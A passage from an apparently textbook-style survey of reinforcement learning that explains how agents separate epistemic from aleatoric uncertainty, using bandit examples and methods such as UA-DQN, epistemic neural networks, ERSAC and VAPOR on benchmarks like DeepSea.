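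The same weights can represent real uncertainty when they describe somebody else's policy. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use them as an observer's prior over how a person will behave. In their example, a commuter has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is better. A model that applies the exponential weights to each day's trip separately still predicts route B on the fifth day. Their model applies Bayes' rule to the four trips as evidence of a lasting policy, and predicts route A.

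In the corridor, an observer who starts from the return-weighted distribution (with a goal worth 1) expects the person to press "up" on the middle square with probability 0.34. If the person follows a deterministic policy, seeing this once raises the observer's probability for the next time to 1. Laidlaw and Dragan also allow random policies, so their model adapts more gradually. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, it predicted human players about as well as a model trained on far more human data, and it adapted within a single game of under three minutes. The observer doesn't know which policy the person follows, and each observed action gives some information about it. Tolpin's agent has nothing comparable to learn unless someone adds a way for it to learn about its preferences.

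### Drawing again at every step

Tolpin describes two ways for the agent to choose actions after training. It can draw an action the first time it visits a state and use that action in that state for the rest of the episode, which amounts to following one sampled policy. Or it can draw a new action from the network at every step. Tolpin prefers the second method and interprets it as a recurrent form of Thompson sampling.

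Thompson sampling worked on the chain of squares because it kept one draw for a whole episode, while drawing afresh at each step took exponentially longer to reach the end. When the MDP is known, the agent has nothing to discover, so drawing afresh need not do harm and can even help. Suppose an agent has ten steps and two buttons, one that ends the episode with a reward of 1 and one that does nothing. The formula gives the useful button a probability of 0.73. An agent that commits to one drawn policy fails in 27% of episodes, while one that draws afresh at each step fails in about two in a million.

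But that agent no longer follows any of the weighted policies. The useless button's 27% went to a policy that presses it ten times in a row, and fresh draws almost never produce that sequence. The agent executes a single stochastic policy, with the same form as one from Soft Actor-Critic. Its last action in a state doesn't help predict its next one there, and this same assumption made the day-by-day model fail on Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter.

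Tolpin also suggests a compromise for training, in which a particle usually repeats its stored action but sometimes draws a new one. This would keep a single bad choice, such as walking into a wall, from ruining a whole policy.

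## Estimating both uncertainties inside a learning agent

Tolpin's agents knew their environments, so a correct measure of their ignorance would always have been zero. An agent that is still learning needs two numbers, one for its ignorance of the environment and one for the randomness that will remain once it has learned the environment. An agent built on neural networks can't get these numbers by listing every possible environment, so most methods start from an identity about variance.

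### Splitting the variance

Let $G$ be the return of a fixed policy, $M$ the environment, $\mu_M$ the average return in $M$, and $\mu$ the average over all the environments the agent considers possible. The distance of a return from the overall average has two parts:

$$G-\mu = (G-\mu_M) + (\mu_M-\mu).$$

Squaring and averaging gives the average square of each part plus a cross term. The cross term vanishes, because within any one environment $G-\mu_M$ averages to zero. This leaves the law of total variance:

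$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid M)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid M]\big).$$

The first term is the average variance within each possible environment, which is aleatoric. The second is the variance of the average returns across environments, which is epistemic. For one pull of each arm:

| Arm | Total variance | Within environments | Across environments |
|---|---|---|---|
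| Safe arm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin arm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sealed arm | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Noisy sealed arm (pays with probability 0.9 or 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

If the noisy sealed arm pays 1 on the first pull, the variance across environments falls from 0.16 to 0.058, while the variance within environments stays at 0.09. For the total payoff of ten pulls, predicted before the first one, the variance within environments is 0.9, ten times its value for one pull. The variance across environments is 16, a hundred times its value for one pull, because the same unknown bias affects every pull.

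The first term includes variance from the agent's own random choice of actions. Suppose an agent knows that one arm gives a reward of 0 and another gives a reward of 1, and picks between them with equal probability. Its return has a variance of 0.25, which falls entirely in the first term because the agent knows the environment, even though the environment has no randomness.

Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of split to neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. They used it to choose informative data points and to find policies that balance expected cost against model errors and noise in the outcomes.

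### Quantiles and disagreement

The usual estimator combines two techniques. One of them, *distributional* reinforcement learning, trains a network to predict the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. A common algorithm, QR-DQN, predicts quantiles, the values below which given shares of the returns fall. To learn the 90% quantile, training penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the prediction settles where 90% of returns lie below it. After enough pulls of the coin arm, half the quantiles are 0 and half are 1. The spread of the quantiles estimates the randomness of the return.

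The second technique is an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights and are often trained on different samples of the data. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, so the size of their disagreement estimates the agent's ignorance.

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two. Write $y_i(\theta)$ for the $i$-th quantile that a network with weights $\theta$ predicts. Then

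$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i(\theta))\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta(y_i(\theta))\big].$$

The first formula measures the variance between the networks' predictions at each quantile, then averages it over the quantiles. The second averages the networks' predictions at each quantile, then measures the variance of the resulting quantiles. The two add up to the total variance, but they divide it differently from the earlier two terms. Suppose half the networks predict the good version of the noisy sealed arm and half predict the bad one. All of them put the lowest tenth of the quantiles at 0 and the highest tenth at 1, but they disagree about the 80% in between. The epistemic part is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 and the aleatoric part is 0.05, whereas the table gives 0.16 for the epistemic part and 0.09 for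 the aleatoric part.

The difference arises because Clements and colleagues count uncertainty about every quantile, and so about the shape of the distribution as well as its mean. Suppose an arm is equally likely to be one that always pays 0.5 or one that pays 0 or 1 on a fair coin flip. Its mean is 0.5 either way, so the variance of the mean across environments is zero, but half of the total variance is epistemic under the quantile formulas. An agent that cares only about average reward has no reason to find out which arm it has, while a cautious agent might.

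Clements and colleagues show that the spread of a single network's quantiles is a biased estimate of their aleatoric term. On the noisy sealed arm, it would average 0.09 instead of 0.05. Their correction matters most when data are scarce. A barely trained network may scatter its quantiles because its weights are random, and this looks just like noise in the environment. A second network will scatter them differently, so comparing the two exposes the scatter as ignorance. With networks $A$ and $B$, they estimate

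$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i(\theta_A)-y_i(\theta_B))^2\big], \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{cov}_i\big(y_i(\theta_A),\,y_i(\theta_B)\big).$$

Both estimates are correct on average, and Clements and colleagues show that they become precise with many quantiles if the networks' outputs are uncorrelated. For the sealed arm they are correlated, because each network's quantiles are either all 1 or all 0. The epistemic estimate is 0.5 if the two networks differ and 0 if they agree. These average to the correct 0.25, but the agent measures no uncertainty about an arm it has no information about half the time.

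Their agent, UA-DQN, takes each action's average predicted return, subtracts $\lambda\tilde\sigma_{\text{aleatoric}}$ as a penalty for risk, draws a random value from a distribution centered on that result with variance $\beta\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}$, and picks the action with the highest draw. The designer sets $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

A small grid with a cliff tests the risk penalty. The short route along the edge has an average return of 4.8, but on the ledge the wind has a 5% chance of blowing the agent off. The safe route always returns 4. With $\lambda = 0$ the agent takes the short route, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it learns to take the safe one. A version that measures risk by the spread of a single network's quantiles overestimates the randomness, takes longer to find the safe route and falls more often before finding it.

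The larger test used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with ten training runs per game. UA-DQN clearly outperformed QR-DQN, which outperformed the other agents. At the end of training, 10 to 20% of UA-DQN's actions still did not have the highest estimated value. QR-DQN gets worse when it takes more random actions, so UA-DQN must have chosen its exploratory actions well. But Clements and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero in this test, so the result supports only the epistemic estimate. An earlier version of the paper tested both estimates on four full Atari games, using a rule that weighs an action's expected loss against the information it provides. That agent showed no advantage over QR-DQN.

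*Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) presents an agent that learns faster and scores higher than UA-DQN on MinAtar. Its single network learns a distribution over the quantiles from all the observations, instead of relying on the gap between two networks that keep changing. The comparison leaves out MinAtar's "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the previous action 10% of the time. Without them the games are less random, which makes it somewhat easier to tell randomness from ignorance.

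### Four requirements

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, set out what good estimates should do:

1. Epistemic uncertainty about an environment falls as the agent trains longer in it.
2. An agent that acts on random draws from its epistemic distribution learns faster than one that acts on draws from its aleatoric distribution.
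3. Epistemic uncertainty is higher in environments very unlike the one used for training.
4. Acting on epistemic draws also leads to better results in altered environments.

The second requirement matches the three arms, where an agent that simulated one payment from each arm would keep pulling the coin.

Charpentier and colleagues added four methods of estimating uncertainty to DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates action values with a neural network. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each prediction and measures how much the predictions vary. An ensemble trains several networks and compares their predictions. Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, on top of a network. An evidential network predicts the parameters of a distribution over possible answers and a count of how much evidence it has for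 similar states.

| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with training | no | no | no | yes |
| Epistemic draws learn faster | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Flags unfamiliar environments | no | no | yes | yes |
| Epistemic draws generalise better | yes | yes | no | yes |

Deep kernel learning fails the second and fourth requirements because it produces a single uncertainty estimate that doesn't separate the two kinds. Ensembles, the most popular method, fail the first and third requirements but still help the agent choose actions, so an estimate can be useful for ranking actions even if its size is wrong.

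The tests used three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with five training runs each. To simulate an unfamiliar environment, Charpentier and colleagues replaced the agent's observations with pure noise, which is easier to recognise than a plausible but changed environment. Every method had the most difficulty with disturbances to the agent's actions.

### Choosing what to learn from

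Many agents store their experience and replay it during training, and the estimates can also guide which records they replay. The usual rule favours records with a large prediction error, so the agent keeps returning to noisy ones. For example, an agent that has learned the coin arm's average exactly is still wrong by 0.5 on every toss.

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* takes its rule from a calculation about learning an average. Suppose the agent's belief about the average has variance $\mathcal{E}$ and each observation has noise variance $\mathcal{A}$. For normal distributions, one observation reduces the entropy of the belief by

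$$\tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{A}}\Big),$$

which becomes the priority of the record. Ignorance raises it and noise lowers it, because a noisy observation teaches the agent less.

On the 57 games of the Atari benchmark, with three runs per game, an agent with ten prediction heads and this priority had a higher median score throughout training than an otherwise identical agent that prioritised by prediction error. Using the epistemic estimate alone as the priority also did worse. Training took about 162 hours, compared with 149 for plain QR-DQN. In a smaller test with a different distributional algorithm, this priority did clearly better on four of five games, which were chosen because prioritising by prediction error had helped little on them.

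### Where the estimates go wrong

An ensemble's members can agree while they are all wrong. If every network initially predicts 0 for the sealed arm, their disagreement is zero and the agent has no reason to open it. Networks that start with different predictions can also come to make similar ones, because they share an architecture and a learning rule. The replay method therefore adds the squared distance between the ensemble's average and the observed target to $\mathcal{E}$.

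This extra term makes the priority depend partly on luck again. For the coin arm with a correctly learned average, the squared distance is always 0.25, the same as the noise variance, so the priority stays at $\tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 0.35$ however much the agent has learned. Dividing by the noise still helps, because if the coin paid 10 or 0, its prediction error would rise to 5 but its priority would remain 0.35. The extra term doesn't help with an arm the agent has never pulled, since there is no target to compare with. A common remedy is to add a different fixed random function to each network's output, so that their predictions differ wherever data have not yet corrected them.

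Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as a model's error beyond that of the best possible prediction. If the model can't represent the truth, part of that error will never disappear. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* points out that a constant leftover error makes replay priorities more similar. If two records have reducible errors of 0.9 and 0.1, replay in proportion to error picks the first 90% of the time. If both also have an irreducible error of 10, it picks the first only 52% of the time.

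Before training has converged, the spread of a return distribution mixes the agent's ignorance with randomness in the environment, as the single network did on the cliff. Even after convergence, quantiles tend to miss rare outcomes, so they slightly underestimate the variance.

The hardest problem is carrying uncertainty about later states back to earlier ones. An agent usually learns the value of a state from its estimate of the next state's value, which is also uncertain. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only the uncertainty of a single step. Van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, study an agent that repeatedly updates a distribution over values. In each update, the agent draws a next value from its current distribution, applies the Bellman equation and adds noise for the uncertainty of that step. The result is its new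 distribution. They prove that repeating this update leads to the same final distribution from any starting point. When the policy is fixed, the mean of that distribution is the ordinary value estimate.

An uncertainty estimate can converge to the wrong width. Suppose an agent pulls the sealed arm forever, with each reward worth 0.9 times the one before. The total is 10 or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is 25, while the variance of a single step is 0.25. With that step variance, the process of van der Vaart and colleagues converges to $0.25/(1-0.9^2)$, or about 1.3, because it adds independent noise at every step, whereas the agent's ignorance about the arm is the same at every step. An ensemble can reach the full 25 if each network keeps its own fixed guess about the arm and learns only from its own predictions of later values, because its error then repeats at every step.

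Choosing the action with the highest estimated value biases that estimate upward. Suppose two actions are equally good and the agent's estimate of each is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. The higher estimate is then 0.05 too high on average, and this error spreads to earlier states through the Bellman equation. In experiments by van der Vaart and colleagues, the bias disappeared when the agent chose the action with one random draw of the values and evaluated it with another.

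### Ignorance inside a policy gradient

The ordinary policy gradient uses none of these estimates. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, adds them to the objective, in a policy-gradient version of K-learning:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\tau \ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \bar r(s_t,a_t) + \frac{\sigma^2(s_t,a_t)}{2\tau} + \tau\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

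Here $\bar r$ is the agent's average estimate of the reward, $\sigma^2$ measures its epistemic uncertainty, and the episodes follow its average estimate of the transitions. The policy maximises the sum of the reward, a bonus for uncertain actions and an entropy term, while the temperature $\tau$ minimises it. At the minimum, the average of $\sigma^2/2\tau^2$ equals the policy's entropy, so $\tau$ falls as the agent learns and $\sigma^2$ shrinks.

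For the three arms, with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ for the sealed arm and 0 for the others, the solution has $\tau \approx 0.30$. The agent opens the sealed arm with probability 0.63 and pulls the safe arm with probability 0.21 and the coin arm with probability 0.15. Once it has opened the sealed arm, it always takes the best arm, as in K-learning.

O'Donoghue proves that the exact solution's Bayesian regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors. The practical algorithm, ERSAC, updates the policy and the temperature together by gradient steps and has no such guarantee. It measures $\sigma^2$ by the disagreement among ten reward predictors, and its critic passes the bonus back to earlier states.

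A standard actor-critic solved DeepSea only up to a depth of about 14 within 100,000 episodes. Bootstrapped DQN, which explores with an ensemble of value networks, reached about 50. ERSAC solved every depth up to 100, and the number of episodes it needed grew roughly with the square of the depth. At depth 250, 99 of 100 ERSAC runs reached the goal within a million episodes. An actor-critic with a simple bonus from the same ensemble also reached about 50, so ERSAC's gain beyond that depth came from how it used the uncertainty, not from a better estimate of it.

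Replaying stored experience made the algorithm about four times as data-efficient, but predictors trained on the same reward a hundred times converge on it as if they had a hundred observations. O'Donoghue therefore stores a fixed random disturbance for each predictor with each reward, so that the predictors' disagreement falls with the number of real observations. On the 57 Atari games, ERSAC with replay matched a comparable actor-critic's best median score in about 1.8 times fewer frames.

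The sign of the bonus can be reversed. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, start from a fixed batch of data and a posterior over environments. For each environment $\theta$, $C(\alpha,\theta)$ is the loss of the policy with parameters $\alpha$. Instead of averaging this loss over the posterior $\mu$, they apply a risk measure that emphasises the bad cases. The gradient becomes

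$$\int \xi^*(\theta)\,\mu(\theta)\,\nabla_\alpha C(\alpha,\theta)\,d\theta,$$

an ordinary average of policy gradients, one for each possible environment, with extra weights $\xi^*$. If the agent cares about the worst 10% of environments, those have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of zero. In practice the algorithm samples environments from the posterior and estimates the gradient in each.

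Suppose the policy chooses between the safe arm and the sealed arm, and the designer considers only the worse half of the environments, where the sealed arm is empty. Raising the sealed arm's probability by 0.1 lowers the average over this half by 0.06, compared with 0.01 over all environments. Doing the same with the coin arm lowers both averages by 0.01, because every environment has the same coin. Like Wang and Zhou's method, this one can penalise ignorance alone, but it also allows other loss functions, including ones that penalise luck.

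Dynamic programming usually fails for such objectives because a risk measure over the whole posterior does not break down into separate steps. Wang and colleagues prove that their method approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, though this need not be the best policy. The error halves when the number of iterations and the number of samples both quadruple. In an extended version, the agent gathers new data in each episode, and its policy converges to the best one for the true environment. This convergence cannot hold for an agent too cautious to open the sealed arm.

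Uncertainty estimates can also be used in PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm. PPO limits each update by ignoring any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a fixed proportion, often 20%. Van der Vaart and colleagues replace its value network with an ensemble and let the limit vary from 10% to 40%. The more the networks agree on an action's advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected, the wider the limit. The step size therefore depends on the evidence, unlike in the plain policy gradient. In 20 training runs on each of 16 small environments, the ensemble version greatly reduced regret on several and did no serious harm on the others. A version that needs less computation, because it approximates the distribution with a single network, was much worse on Breakout.

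Even when the networks agree about values, random rewards can still mislead the agent. Suppose it pulls the coin arm and gets 1. If every network correctly values the state at 0.5, they all compute an advantage of 0.5, and the agent widens the limit for an update based entirely on a lucky toss. Only averaging over many tosses corrects this.

### A posterior over a derivative

Another group of methods applies Bayes' rule to the policy gradient. In *Bayesian Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2006), Ghavamzadeh and Engel treat the gradient as an unknown integral over episodes. They place a Gaussian process on part of the integrand and update it with sampled episodes, which gives a mean and covariance for the gradient. The covariance measures how reliable the proposed step is.

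This posterior is over the derivative at the current policy, so it doesn't give the probability that any policy is best. With the safe arm at probability $p$ and the sealed arm at $1-p$, the derivative for the safe arm's parameter is $p(1-p)(0.6-r)$, where $r$ is the sealed arm's payoff. At $p = 0.5$ it is −0.10 or +0.15, with equal probability. At $p = 0.99$ it is −0.004 or +0.006. The agent is now almost certain that the gradient is close to zero, but it is as unsure as before about which arm is better.

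Conversely, an agent that knows its environment perfectly but estimates the gradient from a few simulated episodes will have a wide posterior over that gradient. Simulating more episodes narrows the posterior but teaches the agent nothing about the environment.

### Does the boundary lie in the world?

All the experiments in this section ran on computers, which usually simulate chance with a pseudo-random generator. This program turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random but is completely determined by the seed. Suppose a generator with 32-bit seeds decides the coin arm's payoffs, one toss per turn. The variance is all aleatoric for an agent whose only hypothesis is a fair coin. If an agent instead knows the program and considers all 4.3 billion seeds equally likely, the variance is all epistemic, because each seed fixes the next payoff. After about 40 tosses, this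 second agent could almost certainly identify the seed. It would then pull the coin arm only when that arm was about to pay, and average 0.8 a pull instead of the safe arm's 0.6. The 40 tosses earn 4 less on average than the safe arm would, so identifying the seed is worthwhile if the agent has more than about 60 pulls in total.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) accept this dependence in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?*, an analysis from structural engineering. They call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. Before a building's concrete is poured, uncertainty about its strength is aleatory, because strength varies from batch to batch and testing can't reveal what this building will get. It becomes epistemic once the building stands and an engineer can drill out a sample.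 The paper defends the distinction as practical because it shows where effort could reduce uncertainty.

Critics reply that a practical distinction needs a single meaning. Gruber and colleagues argue that uncertainty has many sources, which do not always fall into these two kinds. Bickford Smith and colleagues complain that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several quantities. The noisy sealed arm supports this complaint, since two reasonable formulas gave it epistemic variances of 0.16 and 0.20.

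While an agent trains, its policy keeps changing and exploits small errors in its value estimates, so the targets it learns from fluctuate even in a deterministic environment. Many algorithms treat the resulting errors as epistemic and measure them with an ensemble. In *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, Özalp (2026) instead treats the fluctuation as aleatoric, measures it with one distributional network, and reports results competitive with leading methods while using less computation. Treating it as aleatoric is reasonable for training the value network, because the network's targets are noisy. But the fluctuation would stop if the policy stopped changing, so it is not randomness in the environment.

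The seeded coin shows that the size of the epistemic part doesn't determine how much an agent can learn from more data. For the agent that knows the program, the coin and the sealed arm both have an epistemic variance of 0.25. One pull of the sealed arm removes all of it, while even twenty-one tosses of the coin remove practically none. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring how much new data would lower the expected loss, which distinguishes the two cases without settling what randomness is.

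Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen add a reason to keep the distinction even when the uncertainty cannot be reduced. Uncertainty about something that affects several parts of a system makes their failures dependent, and an analysis that treats it as independent noise gets the risk wrong. Similarly, if a sealed arm is empty, every pull of it fails.

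## Experiments that tell the two apart

A number labeled "epistemic uncertainty" may not measure what the agent doesn't know. To check, researchers use four kinds of experiment in which ignorance and randomness lead to different results.

| What the experimenter changes | What stays the same | Expected with ignorance | Expected with randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | The environment's noise | Uncertainty shrinks | Uncertainty settles at the true noise |
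| Number of outcomes to predict together | The forecast for each single outcome | Outcomes go up and down together | Outcomes vary independently |
| Number of steps to an informative reward | The reward and the total cost of reaching it | An agent that explores what it doesn't know needs moderately more episodes | An agent that acts at random needs twice as many episodes per extra step |
| Noise with nothing to learn in it | Everything the agent can learn | A bonus for ignorance fades | A bonus for surprise never fades |

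### More data

With O'Donoghue's biased coin, the belief about the bias narrows as flips accumulate, while single outcomes stay as variable as before. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer plot such a belief next to the output of a distributional learner, which doesn't narrow because it predicts the spread of outcomes. Both are called distributions, but only the spread of beliefs is useful for exploration.

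Defenders of dropout treat each random pattern of switched-off units as one draw from an approximate posterior over functions. In 2016 Osband objected that this can't be right if the designer fixes the dropout rate in advance, since a posterior has to narrow as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer later stated the argument as a lemma. Training minimizes the average loss over the data and the random patterns. If every record appears a thousand times instead of once, that average doesn't change, so training has the same solution and the predictions have the same spread.

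Suppose a network has a single weight per arm and a dropout rate of one in ten, and the agent has found that the sealed arm pays 1. The weight that minimizes the average squared error is 1, so the network predicts 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.3. This spread is the same after one pull and after a million. An agent that treats these predictions as draws from its beliefs will go back to the safe arm on one pull in ten forever, losing 400 in reward over 10,000 pulls. An arm it has never tried, whose weight is still near zero, shows almost no spread. Using a hundred weights per arm instead of one reduces the standard deviation to 0.03, so this measure of uncertainty depends on the network's width and dropout rate, not on the amount of evidence.

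The main reply is to learn the rate from the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that the rate must fall as data accumulate, and point out that trying out many rates by hand is impossible in reinforcement learning, where the dataset grows with every episode. They minimize

$$\text{average prediction loss} + \frac{1}{N}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\text{prior}\big),$$

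where $N$ is the number of records and $q$ is the distribution over weights that dropout produces. The KL term contains the entropy of the on-off choices, with a negative sign, so it pushes the rate towards one half. The prediction loss pushes the rate down, and with more data it dominates. Gradient methods can't adjust the probability of an all-or-nothing switch directly, so Gal and colleagues replace each switch with a number between 0 and 1 that is nearly always close to one end.

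They tested this on points scattered around a straight line, with noise whose standard deviation they set to 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the epistemic estimate fell and the aleatoric estimate approached 1. The learned dropout rates started near 0.5 and ended between 0.2 and 0.4. The agent's uncertainty also fell as it collected data in a model-based reinforcement-learning task.

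This answers the objection about direction but leaves open whether the size is right. Osband and colleagues note that the method has no guarantee on how fast it converges or how far it is from exact inference. The one-weight network shows how large the error can be. Assume noise with a standard deviation of 1, a very flat prior, and ten observations that all equal 1. Minimizing the objective gives a dropout rate of 0.7% and a spread of about 0.08, while the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.32. The spread shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, whereas the exact one shrinks with the square root. An agent that relied on it would stop exploring far too early. (Large networks may err the other way, since the entropy term grows with the number of units.)

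An uncertainty estimate can therefore easily pass the test of adding data without tracking what the agent doesn't know. A bonus of one over the square root of the number of pulls shrinks as any arm is pulled, even if the arm is a coin the agent already knew to be fair. The test also needs new observations, because replaying old ones can shrink an estimate too, as it would have done with ERSAC's reward predictors.

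### Predicting several outcomes at once

Telling the coin arm from the sealed arm takes forecasts for several pulls, not just one. For the noisy sealed arm, these forecasts fall between those for the other two.

| Arm | Pays once | Pays twice in a row | Pays ten times in a row | Covariance of two pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin arm | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Noisy sealed arm | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
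| Sealed arm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last column matches the epistemic part of the variance in the law of total variance, and this is no accident. Within a given environment $M$, two pulls $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are independent and each has the mean $\mu_M$, so their product averages $\mu_M^2$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2) = \mathbb{E}_M[\mu_M^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_M[\mu_M]\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_M(\mu_M).$$

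A tester can thus measure the epistemic uncertainty implied by a model's forecasts without access to its weights or any list of environments. The tester can also score the forecasts. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. On one pull of the sealed arm, an agent that mistakes it for a coin and an agent that understands it both receive a penalty of one bit. Over ten pulls, the mistaken agent's total penalty is ten bits, while the other's is still one.

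Ordinary neural networks give only single forecasts, and multiplying those amounts to treating every arm as a coin. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, define a class of networks that can do better. Besides the input $x$, such a network receives a random index $z$, and the forecast for several outcomes uses the same index throughout:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big].$$

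If half the indices predict a full sealed arm and half an empty one, the product inside the brackets is 1 or 0, and the average is one half for any number of wins. An ensemble fits this form, with the member's number as the index. So does dropout, with the pattern of missing units as the index, provided the pattern stays the same for all the outcomes. Osband, Wen and colleagues also propose the epinet, a small add-on that takes the index and the internal features of an existing network. With it, a conventional network made better joint predictions than ensembles of more than a hundred networks, using a small fraction of the computation.

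The same group built *The Neural Testbed* (2022), a benchmark for such forecasts. It generates classification problems from random neural networks, so the group knows the true probabilities. They train each method on data from a problem, then score its forecasts of single outcomes and of many outcomes jointly. Some popular Bayesian methods for neural networks did well on single outcomes and badly on joint ones. Joint scores also correlated with performance on decision problems built from the same random networks, as the three-arm example would suggest, because even perfect forecasts of single outcomes don't tell an agent which arm is worth opening.

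Pairs of answers can be used for training as well as testing. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on two independent answers to the same question, giving it one as input while it predicts the other. If the model already predicts the true probabilities, the first answer doesn't help, since the answers are independent given the question. The more the first answer changes the model's forecast of the second, the more uncertain the model was about the true probabilities. On the coin arm, a trained model still forecasts one half after seeing a 1, while on the sealed arm it becomes certain of the second answer. The paper proves that if a model uses the first answer exactly as much as it helps, its estimates of its own uncertainty are calibrated: among the questions that it treats alike, the true probabilities vary by as much as it predicts. The method outperformed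 existing ones on ambiguous images, synthetic language data and a navigation task.

A model trained on pairs of answers can reveal uncertainty that an ensemble misses. If an ensemble's members are all too simple for the data, they can agree on a wrong answer. In the same situation, a model trained on pairs will predict the second answer better when given the first, which shows that it lacks knowledge. However, this method needs data with two real answers to each question, which records of an agent's experience seldom contain.

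A joint forecast also depends on which outcomes the tester groups together. Suppose the tester replaces the sealed arm before every episode, and the agent knows that half of all such arms are full. Two pulls in one episode always give the same result, but results from different episodes are independent, like coin tosses. The agent's uncertainty looks like ignorance within an episode, but over many episodes it is a known frequency. If the inputs in a test are mostly unrelated, one outcome carries almost no information about the next, and every method appears to do equally well. The tester therefore has to repeat the same input or use closely related ones.

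### A reward many steps away

Even a correct estimate is of little use if the agent doesn't act on it consistently. DeepSea, a family of problems that Osband and others designed, tests whether it does. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with $L$ rows and $L$ columns. At each step it moves down one row and left or right one column. Each move right carries a penalty of $0.01/L$, and moves left carry none. The only positive reward, 1, is in the bottom right corner, and the agent reaches it only by going right every time. That plan gives a total reward of 0.99, but the agent learns from early episodes only that moving right reduces its reward.

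Only the depth $L$ varies, while the reward and the total penalty stay the same. As on the chain of squares, an agent that picks its moves by coin toss needs exponentially many episodes to find the reward, here about $2^L$. An agent that keeps a single plan for a whole episode can find it much sooner.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compared three algorithms under the same prior. As the grid grew, Thompson sampling and K-learning needed only moderately more episodes, while the number soft Q-learning needed grew as $2^L$. The pattern was the same when they repeated the experiment with small neural networks, using ensembles of 20 for Thompson sampling and K-learning.

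Those ensembles also used fixed random functions, the remedy for networks that agree where they have no data. Without them, every network might predict zero everywhere, because all the rewards an agent sees before it finds the corner are zero or slightly less. Osband and colleagues show that for linear models with normal noise, training on slightly perturbed data with such functions gives exact samples from the posterior. Take an unknown average with a standard normal prior and one observation $y$ with noise of variance 1. Add random noise $\varepsilon$ to the observation, draw a value $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, and choose the number that minimizes the sum of the squared distances to both. The result is

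$$\frac{y+\varepsilon+\tilde\theta}{2},$$

which has mean $y/2$ and variance $1/2$, just like the posterior. For neural networks there is no such guarantee.

Tarbouriech and colleagues ran the exact version of VAPOR on DeepSea, averaging over ten runs. As the depth increased, VAPOR had the lowest learning time, ahead of Thompson sampling, K-learning and a method that adds noise to estimated rewards. So the optimism that sends VAPOR down the chain of squares in the first episode helps here. The ranking on DeepSea doesn't measure the accuracy of a posterior, because Thompson sampling draws from the exact one and still took longer to learn than VAPOR.

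VAPOR-lite, a simplified version of the method for Atari games, adds two terms to a policy-gradient objective. The first is a bonus for each action equal to its epistemic uncertainty $\hat\sigma$, and the second is an entropy term that weights each action by the same $\hat\sigma$. An action the agent knows well therefore gets no entropy bonus. For the three arms, with $\hat\sigma$ at 0.5 for the sealed arm and 0 for the others, the best policy chooses the sealed arm with probability 0.82, the safe arm otherwise, and never the coin. ERSAC, which uses one temperature for all actions, still chose the coin with probability 0.15.

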